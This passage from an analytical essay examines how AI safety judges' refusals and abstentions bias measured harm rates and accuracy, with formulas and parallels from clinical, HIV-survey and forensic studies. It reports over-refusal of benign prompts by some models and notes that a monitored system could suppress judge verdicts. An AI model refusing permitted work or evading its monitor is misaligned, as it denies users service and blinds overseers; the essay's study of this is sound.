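The error from averaging only answered items has a simple formula. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean of $Z$ over items with a verdict and $\mu_0$ the mean over items without one. The mean over all items is a weighted average of the two:

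$$E[Z] = P(R=1)\,\mu_1 + P(R=0)\,\mu_0$$

Subtract this from $\mu_1$. Since $1-P(R=1)$ equals $P(R=0)$, the result is

$$\mu_1 - E[Z] = P(R=0)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

The bias from ignoring missing verdicts is the missing share times the difference between the answered and missing means. In the running example, 6% of the transcripts have no verdict. The harmful share is 6.4% among the answered transcripts and 66.7% among the skipped ones. The bias is 0.06 × (6.4% − 66.7%), or −3.6 percentage points, which is the gap between 6.4% and the true 10%.

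The formula also shows that a plain average is unbiased whenever $\mu_1=\mu_0$. This can happen by luck even when verdicts are missing not at random, but an evaluator has no reason to count on it. A larger sample does not reduce the bias. Judging 100,000 transcripts instead of 1,000 would only cut the random error by a factor of ten.

The bias from missing verdicts depends on their share of the group being averaged, so they can bias recall much more than accuracy. In the running example, selective accuracy is 94.7%. Even if the judge would have mislabelled all 60 skipped transcripts, its accuracy over the full set would be 89.0%, a bias of 5.7 points. Recall covers only the 100 harmful transcripts, and 40 of them have no verdict. If the judge would have flagged half of those 40, the 90% recall on answered items would be too high by 0.4 × (90% − 50%), or 16 points. If it would have flagged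 none, the bias would be 36 points.

### Why the evaluator cannot tell from the answered items

To apply the formula, the evaluator needs $\mu_0$, the mean over the items she did not observe. Chen and colleagues show where the information runs out, using customer ratings that some customers never leave. Let $\alpha(z)$ be the share of all items that have value $z$ and also have a verdict, and let $\pi(z)$ be the chance of a verdict for items with value $z$. Then

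$$P(Z=z) = \frac{\alpha(z)}{\pi(z)}$$

The evaluator can estimate $\alpha(z)$ by counting. In the running example, it is 6% for harmful transcripts. But to estimate $\pi(z)$, she would have to know how many harmful transcripts the judge skipped. If she assumes that a harmful transcript has a 60% chance of getting a verdict, she estimates that 10% of transcripts are harmful, and if she assumes 50%, her estimate rises to 12%.

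Knowing the topics narrows the range of possibilities in general, but it does not remove the problem. The hacking transcripts could have come about in any of these ways:

| Harmful transcripts among the 60 skipped | Harmful hacking transcripts with a verdict | Harmless hacking transcripts with a verdict | True harmful share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 of 40 | 20 of 80 | 6% |
| 40 | 40 of 80 | 20 of 40 | 10% |
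| 60 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 12% |

Without labels for the skipped transcripts, the evaluator sees 40 harmful and 20 harmless hacking transcripts with a verdict, and 60 without one, in every row. Reweighting by topic gives her 10% each time, which is correct only in the middle row, where the verdicts are missing at random. She cannot find out which row she is in by running a statistical test on these data or by collecting a larger sample of the same kind.

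She can partly test whether verdicts are missing completely at random by comparing coverage across topics. Here coverage is 50% for hacking and 100% for everything else, so the verdicts are not missing completely at random. Equal coverage across topics would not have shown that they were, because refusals could still depend on harm within each topic.

If a validation set has human labels for every item, the evaluator can count the harmful transcripts the judge skipped. Suppose the judge answered 40 of 80 harmful hacking transcripts and 20 of 40 harmless ones. Coverage is 50% in both groups, which is some evidence that harm doesn't affect whether the judge answers once topic is taken into account. If it had instead answered 40 of 100 harmful transcripts and all 20 harmless ones, harm would clearly matter. Each group needs a fair number of items, however. With 40 harmless hacking transcripts,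 the 95% margin of error around 50% coverage is about 15 points either way, so the evaluator could easily miss a moderate difference.

Whether verdicts are missing at random also depends on which labels are available. Suppose a judge's refusals depend only on topic and harm. Its verdicts are then missing at random in the validation set, where harm is recorded for every item, but missing not at random on unlabelled transcripts, where it isn't. To apply a correction from the validation set to new transcripts, the evaluator has to assume that the coverage rates still hold. They may not if the provider changes its filter or the new transcripts contain worse behaviour. The evaluator can check by having people label some of the new transcripts that the judge skipped.

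Even with harm labels, we cannot tell whether the judge would have recognised the harm in the transcripts it skipped. If a filter blocked the most blatant transcripts, which the judge would have found easy, the 90% recall on answered items would understate the judge's recall on the full set. It could overstate that recall if the skipped transcripts were long and technical.

### Is there a verdict to be missing?

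A transcript is harmful or harmless whatever the judge does, so it makes sense to call a harm label missing. But when a judge declines, there may be no verdict that the evaluator failed to see.

Rao and Callison-Burch assume that a judge has a *latent verdict* even when it abstains, namely the label it would have chosen if abstaining had not been an option. Their model uses a separate indicator for whether the judge abstained. The evaluator sees CANNOT_ASSESS if it did and the latent verdict otherwise. The model treats human annotators the same way, though Rao and Callison-Burch note that annotators typically abstain for a different reason, an ambiguous grading criterion.

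Rao and Callison-Burch use latent verdicts to show that an evaluator who drops abstentions estimates agreement between human and judge on the items where both committed to an answer. This generally differs from the agreement they would reach if both had to answer every item. Rao and Callison-Burch first say that the two are equal under assumptions such as missing at random given recorded features, or missing completely at random. Their reporting checklist requires missing completely at random, which is correct for a figure with no reweighting. In the hacking example, verdicts are missing at random, but dropping items still gave 6.4% instead of 10%.

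How real a latent verdict is depends on why the verdict is missing. When an evaluator withholds verdicts below a confidence threshold, the judge has already produced them, and the evaluator can read them in the logs. When a judge chooses N/A, the evaluator can ask again without that option, and Lee and colleagues' two runs provide such pairs of answers. When a judge refuses an item under one wording but labels it under another, which Bellibatlu and colleagues measure with their refusal discordance rate, the label is at least a candidate for the latent verdict. When a judge refuses an item every time, the latent verdict is a guess about how a different system, such as the same model without its provider's filter, would label the item.

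A latent verdict may be worthless even if the evaluator can obtain it. GPT-5.1 gave full marks without seeing the spiral drawing, which is better evidence of what happens when a judge has to guess than of any opinion it was withholding. Lee and colleagues excluded N/A responses from their scores and reported their frequency separately.

### Refusal as part of the outcome

Drug trials face a similar problem when patients stop taking a treatment or die before the final measurement. The main international guideline on this problem is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators. Researchers who follow it define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before they choose a statistical method.

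ICH separates missing data from *intercurrent events*. Missing data are values that would have been meaningful for the estimand but were not collected. An intercurrent event happens after treatment begins and affects what a measurement means or whether it can exist. A patient's later blood pressure is missing if she leaves the study, but if she dies there is no later blood pressure, and ICH says researchers should not generally regard it as missing. Stopping treatment is also an intercurrent event, but researchers can often still measure the patient afterwards.

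The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events. Each has a fairly natural counterpart for judges:

| Strategy | In a drug trial | For a judge that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's outcome whether or not the event occurred | How accurate is the final label, whoever supplies it after a refusal? |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if the event had not occurred | How accurate would the judge be if it had not refused? |
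| Composite | Make the event part of the outcome, for instance as a failure | What share of harmful transcripts does the judge flag? |
| While on treatment | Use outcomes up to the event | How accurate is a monitor up to the point in a session where it refuses? |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not (or would) have the event | How accurate is the judge on items that it would answer? |

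The hypothetical strategy uses the latent verdict. In the hacking example, suppose the judge flagged 34 of the 40 harmful hacking transcripts it answered, and all 20 of the other harmful transcripts. If it had answered the 40 it skipped and done equally well on them, it would have flagged 34 more, for a recall of 88%. Under the composite strategy, with a refusal counted as a failure to flag, recall is 54%. On the transcripts it answered, recall is 90%. Each figure is the correct answer to a different question, so the evaluator has to decide which question she is asking.

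ICH accepts hypothetical estimands but wants the scenario spelled out. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that she did not need it. "If the judge had not refused" is just as vague, because it could mean that the provider switched off its filter or that the evaluator found a better prompt or used another model. ICH also doubts that it is useful to regulators to ask how patients would have fared if they had stayed on a drug whose side effects made them stop, and notes that being unable to tolerate a treatment may itself be evidence that it fails. By the same reasoning, a monitor that cannot process harmful transcripts may be unfit for its job, even if it would have labelled them well.

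The composite strategy doesn't require guessing what the judge would have said, but the evaluator must score each missing verdict according to its consequences. Counting a refusal as a miss is reasonable if the transcript then passes unchecked, but wrong if the system blocks every transcript the judge refuses.

When two judges skip different items, comparing their selective accuracy can mix differences between the judges with differences between the items. ICH discusses the same problem in drug trials under principal strata. Patients who tolerate drug A may differ from those who tolerate drug B, so comparing the two groups mixes the effects of the drugs with differences between the patients. Although a patient in an ordinary trial gets only one treatment, an evaluator can give every transcript to both judges and compare them on the ones both answered. That comparison is fair for those transcripts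 as long as the judges' refusals do not change much from run to run, but it leaves out every transcript that either judge refused.

Which reading suits an evaluation depends largely on the judge's role. When a team is deciding whether to deploy a judge as a monitor, the judge itself is being evaluated. Its refusals are part of its performance, so the composite strategy fits. When a team wants to compare two models' abilities, or decide whether to ask a provider to lift a filter, the hypothetical strategy is more useful because it estimates what the judge could do if nothing blocked its verdicts. When a team uses the judge to measure how often a chatbot causes harm, each refusal is missing data, because the chatbot either caused harm in that case or didn't, and the judge hasn't recorded which.

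Even in medicine, the boundary between a measurement that is missing and one that does not exist is not always clear. After more than five years of experience with the ICH guideline, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Topics requiring clarification*, asked ICH to explain what it means for a measurement to "exist". For example, when a laboratory mishandles a sample, some researchers call this an intercurrent event because it leaves no measurement. Others say that the value existed and would have been useful, so it is missing. Fletcher and colleagues want ICH to distinguish failures to obtain a measurement from events after which there is nothing left to measure.

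Malformed output often resembles the mishandled sample, because the judge may have reached a verdict that the software could not read. A label that looks valid can also hide a judge's failure. In a side experiment in *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to prompts about biological research, three judges labelled the same 2,298 replies. Writer's Palmyra X5 labelled 58.1% of them "non_responsive", while the other two judges gave that label to 17.3% and 10.5%. The researchers read the affected replies, found long technical answers, and concluded that the judge had failed. Anyone who took the label at face value would have concluded that the tested models had not answered.

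Researchers can treat missing verdicts differently depending on their cause. ICH expects researchers to use different strategies for different events and advises them to record why each value is missing. Someone scoring a monitor could treat server timeouts as missing data and refusals as failures to flag, but only if their software stored the cause of each missing verdict.

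## How does selective refusal distort a safety conclusion?

Teams that use a judge to measure how often a chatbot or agent does harm usually report the harmful share of the items that received a verdict. If the judge skips harmful items more often than harmless ones, this share is too low. The error can make the more dangerous of two systems look safer, and the usual correction for judge mistakes does not remove it.

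### The odds formula

Let $h$ be the true harm rate. Let $\pi_h$ be the chance that the judge gives a verdict on a harmful item, and $\pi_s$ the chance that it gives one on a harmless item. To isolate the effect of refusals, assume for now that every verdict is correct.

Harmful items with a verdict make up a share $h\pi_h$ of all items, and harmless items with a verdict make up $(1-h)\pi_s$. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of harm among answered items, meaning the number of harmful items for each harmless one:

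$$\frac{h_{\text{ans}}}{1-h_{\text{ans}}} = \frac{h}{1-h}\times\frac{\pi_h}{\pi_s}$$

In the running example, 100 transcripts are harmful and 900 are harmless, so the true odds of harm are 0.111. The judge answered 60% of the harmful transcripts and 97.8% of the harmless ones, a ratio of 0.614. Multiplying the true odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.068 among the answered transcripts, of which 60 are harmful and 880 are harmless. The harm rate among answered transcripts is therefore 6.4%, although the true rate is 10%.

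The distortion depends on the ratio of the two response rates, not their level. If a judge skipped half of the harmful items and half of the harmless ones, it would cover only 50% of the items, but the harmful share of its verdicts would be right apart from random error. The judge in the running example covers 94% of the items but understates the harmful share by more than a third.

High coverage is even less reassuring when harm is rare. If only 1% of transcripts are harmful and the two response rates stay the same, coverage rises to 97.4% because there are fewer harmful transcripts to skip. But the measured harm rate is 0.62%, which is 38% below the true rate.

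An evaluator who knew the ratio could divide the observed odds by it to recover the true odds, but she would need harm labels for the items the judge skipped to find the ratio.

### A parallel from HIV surveys

Surveys of HIV infection have the same weakness, and in a few cases researchers learned the status of people who declined to take part.

Reniers, Araya and colleagues (2009), in *Implications of the HIV testing protocol for refusal bias in seroprevalence surveys*, describe a hospital in Addis Ababa where patients could take an HIV test and hear the result, take it without hearing the result, or refuse it. Of the 1,168 who chose to hear the result, 27.5% had HIV, compared with 49.6% of the 164 who took the test without hearing it. A survey that required everyone to hear the result would have lost the second group and reported a prevalence of 27.5% instead of about 30%. In terms of the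 odds formula, it would have kept about 80% of the infected patients and 91% of the uninfected ones. Another 215 patients refused any test, so their status is unknown.

Consent also varied widely by ward and by counsellor. The outright refusal rate was below 10% for some counsellors and between 20% and 43% for others. The closest equivalent for AI judges is the choice of judge or prompt, which can change the number of missing verdicts even when the items stay the same.

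A Brazilian study, *Transitioning from antenatal surveillance surveys to routine HIV testing*, used HIV results from a separate survey of pregnant women, including 5,428 who had refused the routine test. The infection rate was 0.59% among those who refused and 0.33% among those who accepted. Excluding the women who refused lowered the estimated infection rate for the whole group by 10.8%.

Adjusting for age, region and other observed factors may not help. *HIV status and participation in HIV surveillance* points out that such reweighting fails if infection itself affects who takes part, which makes the data missing not at random.

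These surveys show that a modest difference in response rates can shift a headline figure even when most people take part. Only the arithmetic carries over to AI judges, because people may avoid a test for fear of the result, while judges refuse for other reasons.

### When the more harmful system looks safer

Selective refusal can also distort the ranking of systems, because the ratio $\pi_h/\pi_s$ depends on the text the judge reads, which differs between systems. If the bias were the same for all of them, a biased harm rate might still be good enough for ranking.

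Suppose system A produces harmful output 10% of the time and system B 8% of the time. The judge gives a verdict on 97.8% of each system's harmless outputs. It gives a verdict on 60% of A's harmful outputs and 95% of B's.

| | Truly harmful | Harmful, with verdict | Harmless, with verdict | Harmful share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 of 1,000 | 60 | 880 | 6.4% |
| System B | 80 of 1,000 | 76 | 900 | 7.8% |

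A is more harmful than B but appears safer. A smaller gap in response rates would also have produced this error. With B's response rate at 95%, the ranking is reversed if the judge answers fewer than about 74% of A's harmful outputs.

Such a gap could easily arise if the two systems fail in different ways. A might write complete attack code, which sets off the judge's safety filter, while B might give a few vague hints, which the judge reads and correctly labels as harmful. The judge would then skip the most serious outputs, and A's failure rate would be understated more than B's. The problem is worse if the system being checked can influence whether the judge answers, because harmful behaviour could itself make a verdict less likely.

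More data makes an evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 1,000 outputs per system, the apparent gap of 1.4 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a careful evaluator would report no clear difference. With 10,000 outputs per system, the margin shrinks to about 0.7 points, and she would report that A is safer.

Comparing coverage gives her a partial warning. Coverage is 94.0% for A and 97.6% for B, and the difference should prompt her to check which outputs the judge skipped. But equal coverage would not rule out distortion. If the judge had scored all 80 of B's harmful outputs and skipped 60 harmless ones, both systems would have 94% coverage, and B's harmful rate would appear to be 8.5%.

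This error did not affect the Portuguese benchmark that Menezes and colleagues ran, because the judge refused the same two prompts for every model. Evaluators can check for selective refusal by comparing which prompts the judge refused for each system.

### When a new judge makes an old system look safer

The same arithmetic applies when the tested system stays the same and the judge changes. Suppose a team monitors an agent whose true harm rate is 10%. The old judge answers 95% of the harmful transcripts and 97.8% of the harmless ones, so the measured harm rate is 9.7%. The team then switches to a new judge that answers only 60% of the harmful transcripts but still 97.8% of the harmless ones. The measured rate drops to 6.4%, although the agent behaves as it did before. If the team also retrained the agent that month, it would probably credit the retraining for the drop.

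Judges from the same company can differ widely in how often they refuse. On the COVID-19 passages that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused on about a quarter of calls.

A newer version of a model can also refuse different items than earlier versions did. *RefusalBench* compared three successive versions of Claude Opus, as tested systems rather than judges, on prompts about biological research. It measured how much more often each version refused "dual-use" prompts, which concern dangerous organisms or toxins, than benign prompts about human proteins. This gap was 65% smaller for Opus 4.7 than for the earlier versions, and Opus 4.7 was no better at picking out the dual-use prompts. A judge that changed in the same way would skip more harmless items relative to harmful ones, which would raise the measured harm rate.

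The team may not know that its judge has changed. Providers sometimes update the model behind an existing name, and Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that such an update could change all their results at once. They therefore store the model identifier that the provider returns with each call.

Running both judges on the same transcripts helps separate a real improvement from a change in refusals. Bellibatlu and colleagues similarly recompute their comparison of judges on the items that every judge answered. In the example above, if the new judge answers only transcripts that the old one also answered, both judges give 6.4% on that shared subset, and the apparent improvement disappears. That figure still understates the true rate of 10%.

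### What correcting for judge errors leaves out

So far every verdict has been correct, but in the running example the judge flags 44 harmless transcripts and clears 6 harmful ones. An evaluator who counts flags gets 98 out of 940 verdicts, or 10.4%. This is very close to the true 10%, but only by luck, because the 44 false alarms almost make up for the 46 harmful transcripts that the judge cleared or skipped.

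False alarms can be far more common than that. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of attempts to make models produce harmful text, people labelled 6,642 outputs that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful and rated 5,205 of them harmless. Such false alarms raise the measured harm rate while selective refusal lowers it, so the final figure could be too high or too low. The study also left out proprietary models, partly because sending harmful queries for judgment often led to suspended accounts. The researchers feared that interrupted runs would bias the selection of data.

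A standard method for removing the effect of judge mistakes comes from disease screening. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to AI judges. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful items and $p$ the share that the judge flags. Let $q_1$ be the judge's recall, also called sensitivity, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of harmless items that it correctly clears. The judge flags some harmful items correctly and some harmless ones by mistake, so

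$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

The evaluator calculates $p$ from the items she wants to measure, and estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ on a separate calibration set that people have labelled.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The raw judge scores were biased for all six models they studied, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. The method also works if harm is more common in the calibration set than in the new data, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

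It does, however, assume that the judge returns one of two labels for every item. If the evaluator drops the non-verdicts first, her inputs from the running example are $p = 98/940$, $q_1 = 54/60$ and $q_0 = 836/880$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.1043+0.95-1}{0.95+0.90-1} = 0.064$$

The correction works perfectly and returns 6.4%, the true harm rate among the 940 answered transcripts. It removes the judge's mistakes but not the effect of the refusals. The raw figure of 10.4% was closer to the rate she wanted because the judge's mistakes, which raised it, happened to offset the refusals, which lowered it.

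The formula can reach the full set if she redefines what it measures. Instead of asking whether the verdict was "harmful" or "safe", she can ask whether the judge flagged the item at all, and every item then has an answer. The judge flagged 98 of all 1,000 transcripts, 54 of the 100 harmful ones and 44 of the 900 harmless ones:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.098-0.0489}{0.54-0.0489} = 0.10$$

This works only if the judge skips harmful and harmless items at the same rates in the new data as in the calibration set, and a filter update could easily change those rates. The smaller denominator, 0.49 instead of 0.85, also magnifies random error. All the inputs must cover the same items. If she combines the flagged share of answered transcripts with error rates over the full set, she gets a wrong estimate of 11.3%.

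To save money, people often label the outputs of one system and reuse the resulting error rates for another, which can distort a comparison between the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judge quality by $J = q_0+q_1-1$, the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. On biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Reusing one set of error rates for both models could produce a confident estimate that the model with more correct answers was worse.

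Selective refusal can create the mismatch Fiedler warns about, though he doesn't study missing verdicts. Suppose the judge's filter removes system A's most blatant outputs. The remaining harmful outputs are subtler, and the judge flags only 70% of them, against 90% of system B's. If the evaluator applies B's error rates to both systems, her corrected estimate is 4.9% for A and 7.8% for B. The correction has widened the gap in the wrong direction, because A's true rate is 10%.

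### When the tested system refuses

No study yet shows a judge's refusals reversing a safety ranking in practice. *Refusal Is Not Scored*, by Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, provides the nearest detailed evidence. It examines what happens when a bias audit discards refusals, but in its experiment the refusals came from the tested system, not the judge.

The researchers asked three small models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, about American or North Korean people who had, or had recovered from, a mental health condition. Of the responses, 360 concerned feelings, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to the person, and 360 concerned actions, such as whether to help the person with housing. Audits of this kind often delete replies like "I can't assist with that request" and score the rest.

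Excluding refusals would remove 154 of the 720 responses, all from Llama 3.1. On the questions about feelings, Llama refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15 (95% interval 1.52 to 3.31). On the questions about actions, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60, a ratio of 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07). Twenty of those 58 refusals contained a curly apostrophe, and a filter that looked only for straight ones would have missed them and lowered the ratio to 1.15.

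Kashif and colleagues then scored the responses with seven instruments, first without the refusals and then with them. Three were conventional tools (the word lists Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex, and the classifier toxic-bert), and four were AI judges. The table shows how biased the responses about North Koreans appeared relative to those about Americans, so 2 means twice as biased. It leaves out toxic-bert and the two Gemma judges, which flagged either almost nothing or almost everything.

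| Instrument | Feelings, refusals dropped | Feelings, refusals included | Actions, refusals dropped | Actions, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | undefined | undefined |

Including the refusals shrank the disparity on every instrument in the table except HurtLex. Llama had refused North Korean prompts about twice as often, and the instruments scored most refusals as unbiased, so adding them diluted the North Korean group more. On the questions about feelings, 43 of the 180 North Korean responses and 20 of the 180 American ones were refusals, leaving 137 and 160 answers. If an instrument flags none of the refusals, including them multiplies its ratio by 137/160, or 0.86. The Llama judge's ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.03, almost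 exactly that much.

The rise on HurtLex was an accident. The software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the HurtLex list of offensive words. Without that entry, the ratios with refusals included were 0.77 and 0.97.

The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals as biased, and in 10 of those cases its explanation described the refusal itself as unequal service. But it gave the same explanation for refusals of American prompts. A judge that scores one response at a time can't detect that one group is refused more often than another, however accurate its verdicts are.

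The size of these effects does not carry over to judges. All the refusals came from one small model, and Kashif and colleagues note that North Korean prompts may have triggered caution about sanctions instead of bias against a nationality. An audit should also report a tested system's refusal as an outcome, whereas when a judge refuses, somebody else could still label the output it was asked to judge.

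Uneven gaps affect comparisons here too. Dropping the missing items hides the difference between the groups, and scoring them as safe can distort the comparison further. In the running example, with correct verdicts, dropping the 60 skipped transcripts gives a harm rate of 6.4%, and counting them as safe gives 6.0%. The evaluator has to count refusals separately for each group or system, because the pattern isn't visible in any single verdict.

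### When harmless text triggers the refusals

If the judge skips harmless items more often than harmful ones, the ratio $\pi_h/\pi_s$ is above 1 and the measured harm rate is too high. This can happen when harmless text looks alarming, as with the COVID-19 passages that two Claude judges sometimes refused. Tested systems can also refuse harmless requests for this reason. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* reports refusals to rewrite hateful posts. In *RefusalBench*, Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all prompts. A third of the prompts were benign, so it refused at least five in six of those.

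A judge's refusals can inflate the measured harm rate even if they depend only on topic. Suppose 300 of 1,000 transcripts come from medical researchers and 10 of these are harmful, while 90 of the other 700 are harmful. The judge skips half of the medical transcripts at random, which removes 5 harmful and 145 harmless ones. Of the remaining 850 verdicts, 95 are harmful, so the measured rate is 11.2% instead of 10%. In the earlier hacking example, the judge also skipped half of one topic at random, but the measured rate fell because most of those transcripts were harmful. Refusal by topic lowers the measured rate if the topic is more harmful than the rest and raises it if the topic is less harmful.

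Overstating harm can also lead a team to add unnecessary restrictions to a research assistant, or to choose a competitor that looks safer because its users ask about less alarming subjects.

When harm is rare, the same number of refusals can lower the measured rate of harm much more than raise it. In a set with 100 harmful and 900 harmless items, a judge that skips 50 harmful ones halves the measured odds of harm, and coverage stays at 95%. It would have to skip 450 harmless ones to double the odds, and coverage would fall to 55%, which an evaluator would probably notice. With 60 verdicts missing, as in the running example, the measured rate would be 10.6% if all 60 items were harmless and 4.3% if all were harmful.

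## How does the scoring rule for non-verdicts change the accuracy figure?

Missing verdicts affect the judge's accuracy figure as well as the harm rates it produces. An evaluator who tests a judge on labelled data must decide how to score each item the judge skipped. In the running example, accuracy ranges from 89.0% to 94.7% and recall from 54% to 94%, depending on that decision.

### The same 60 transcripts under different rules

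The judge labelled 890 of the 1,000 transcripts correctly and 50 incorrectly. It gave no verdict on 40 harmful transcripts and 20 harmless ones.

| Rule for a non-verdict | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | 94.7% (890/940) | 90% (54/60) | 5.0% (44/880) |
| Count it as cleared | 91.0% (910/1,000) | 54% (54/100) | 4.9% (44/900) |
| Count it as flagged | 93.0% (930/1,000) | 94% (94/100) | 7.1% (64/900) |
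| Count it as wrong | 89.0% (890/1,000) | 54% (54/100) | 7.1% (64/900) |

Accuracy computed without non-verdicts is useful to someone who already has a verdict and wants to know how often such verdicts are right, but it does not measure how often the evaluator gives one.

Counting non-verdicts as cleared or as flagged makes accuracy the share of all incoming transcripts that the whole pipeline sorts correctly. The judge gets credit for the 20 harmless transcripts it skipped if non-verdicts count as cleared, and for the 40 harmful ones it skipped if they count as flagged. Accuracy is two points higher under flagging only because the judge skipped more harmful transcripts than harmless ones, so the difference is not evidence that it can recognise harm in any of the 40.

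Counting non-verdicts as wrong measures how often the judge correctly labels the items it receives, which is reasonable for a team that needs a label for every item. But a pipeline that responds to every non-verdict in the same way would perform better than this figure suggests, because it could not both release the 40 harmful transcripts and block the 20 harmless ones.

The evaluator can also keep "no verdict" as a third class. The judge then flags 54% of the harmful transcripts, clears 6% and gives no verdict on 40%. For the harmless transcripts, the figures are 4.9%, 92.9% and 2.2%. This doesn't produce a single accuracy figure, but readers can calculate every number in the table above from these six percentages and the sizes of the two groups. They couldn't recover the six percentages from only one row of the table.

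### Following the pipeline's default rule

Once a team has decided how to use the judge, the scoring rule is mostly settled, because every pipeline has a default way of handling non-verdicts, whether or not anyone chose it. Software that blocks a transcript only when the verdict is "harmful" lets through every transcript the judge refused to assess, while software that blocks a transcript unless the verdict is "safe" stops them all. Both treat all 940 verdicts identically, but the first catches 54% of the harmful transcripts and the second catches 94%.

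The evaluator should count unjudged items as cleared if the pipeline passes them and as flagged if it blocks them. If the pipeline sends them to a person, the evaluator should score that person's label. With a reviewer who never errs, the running example would reach 95.0% accuracy and 94% recall, but it would require 60 reviews. A team may also set different defaults for different causes, such as retrying malformed replies but blocking refusals, and the scoring should then follow those defaults.

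*Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury*, a medical review, applied the same reasoning to physical tests for torn ankle ligaments. When a patient had too much pain or swelling for the examiner to complete a test, the review counted the result as positive, because a clinician who could not finish the test would become more suspicious of an injury. It counted borderline results as negative.

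Rao and Callison-Burch describe evaluators who turn every CANNOT_ASSESS into UNMET. Whether this flags or clears the unassessed replies depends on how the criterion is worded, so the label names alone may not show which default a scoring rule assumes. UNMET flags a reply if the criterion is "the reply contains no dangerous instructions", but clears it if the criterion is "the reply contains dangerous instructions".

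### Indeterminate medical tests

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because many diagnostic tests sometimes give no clear answer, as when a needle biopsy contains no cells. Under STARD, the main reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should explain how they handled such results. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, a guide to that requirement, notes that they can make up as much as 40% of all results, and that ignoring them can bias accuracy estimates unless they occur at random.

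The guide allows researchers to leave indeterminate results out, report them as a separate category, or reclassify them. Worst-case reclassification counts an indeterminate result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. Best-case reclassification counts all indeterminate results as correct. In the guide's example, a study of scans for appendicitis used the worst case, so an unclear scan in a patient who had appendicitis counted as a missed case.

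Some researchers call the worst-case rule "intention to diagnose". *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends it because dropping unclear cases can leave a study with only the most obviously sick and most obviously healthy patients. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applied it to ChatGPT's classifications of 155 malignant and 145 benign masses. The researchers counted its inconclusive answers as misclassifications, then repeated the analysis without them.

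The worst-case rule gives the AI judge 54% recall and a 7.1% false-alarm rate, the same as the "count it as wrong" row. This avoids inflating the judge's accuracy, but it may also count errors that the pipeline never makes. If the pipeline blocks unjudged items, the 54% recall figure is 40 points too low.

Only some missing results are evidence about the test itself. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023) reports a proposal to put valid inconclusive results in the main table, and invalid ones in a separate table with missing values. An AI judge's permitted abstention is a valid inconclusive result, while a reply cut off because the evaluator set the word limit too low is an invalid one. Refusals are harder to classify, but if the deployed judge will run behind the same provider filter as in the evaluation, its refusals will recur in use and belong in the main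 table.

### Inconclusive bullets

Forensic scientists have argued about the same choice. Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks on two bullets to decide whether one gun fired both. They may report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. US courts consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit such evidence, so the scoring of inconclusive results can affect a trial.

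The largest dispute concerns an experiment by the Ames Laboratory and the FBI, which Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*, describe. They sent bullets and cartridge cases to 173 examiners, who did not know which had come from the same gun. Examiners gave a usable response on 2,842 sets of bullets from different guns. They made 20 false identifications and 961 correct eliminations, and reported the other 1,861 sets as inconclusive. On 1,405 sets from the same gun, they made 1,076 correct identifications and 41 false eliminations, with 288 inconclusive results. These counts give very different error rates under different rules:

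| Treatment of inconclusive results | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Not an error, but in the denominator | 0.7% (20/2,842) | 2.9% (41/1,405) |
| Excluded | 2.0% (20/981) | 3.7% (41/1,117) |
| Half an error | 33.4% | 13.2% |
| An error | 66.2% (1,881/2,842) | 23.4% (329/1,405) |

Chumbley and colleagues used the rule in the top row. Their headline rate for different guns, 0.656%, is also adjusted for differences between examiners. According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), studies of this kind almost always treat inconclusive results as correct.

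Chumbley and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that "inconclusive" is the proper answer when a gun does not leave enough marks to support a conclusion. The experiment also made eliminations unusually hard because examiners did not have the gun and did not know how many shots separated the bullets. Some laboratories forbid eliminations in those circumstances. One participant wrote of being very confident that certain bullets came from different guns but still hesitating to eliminate them.

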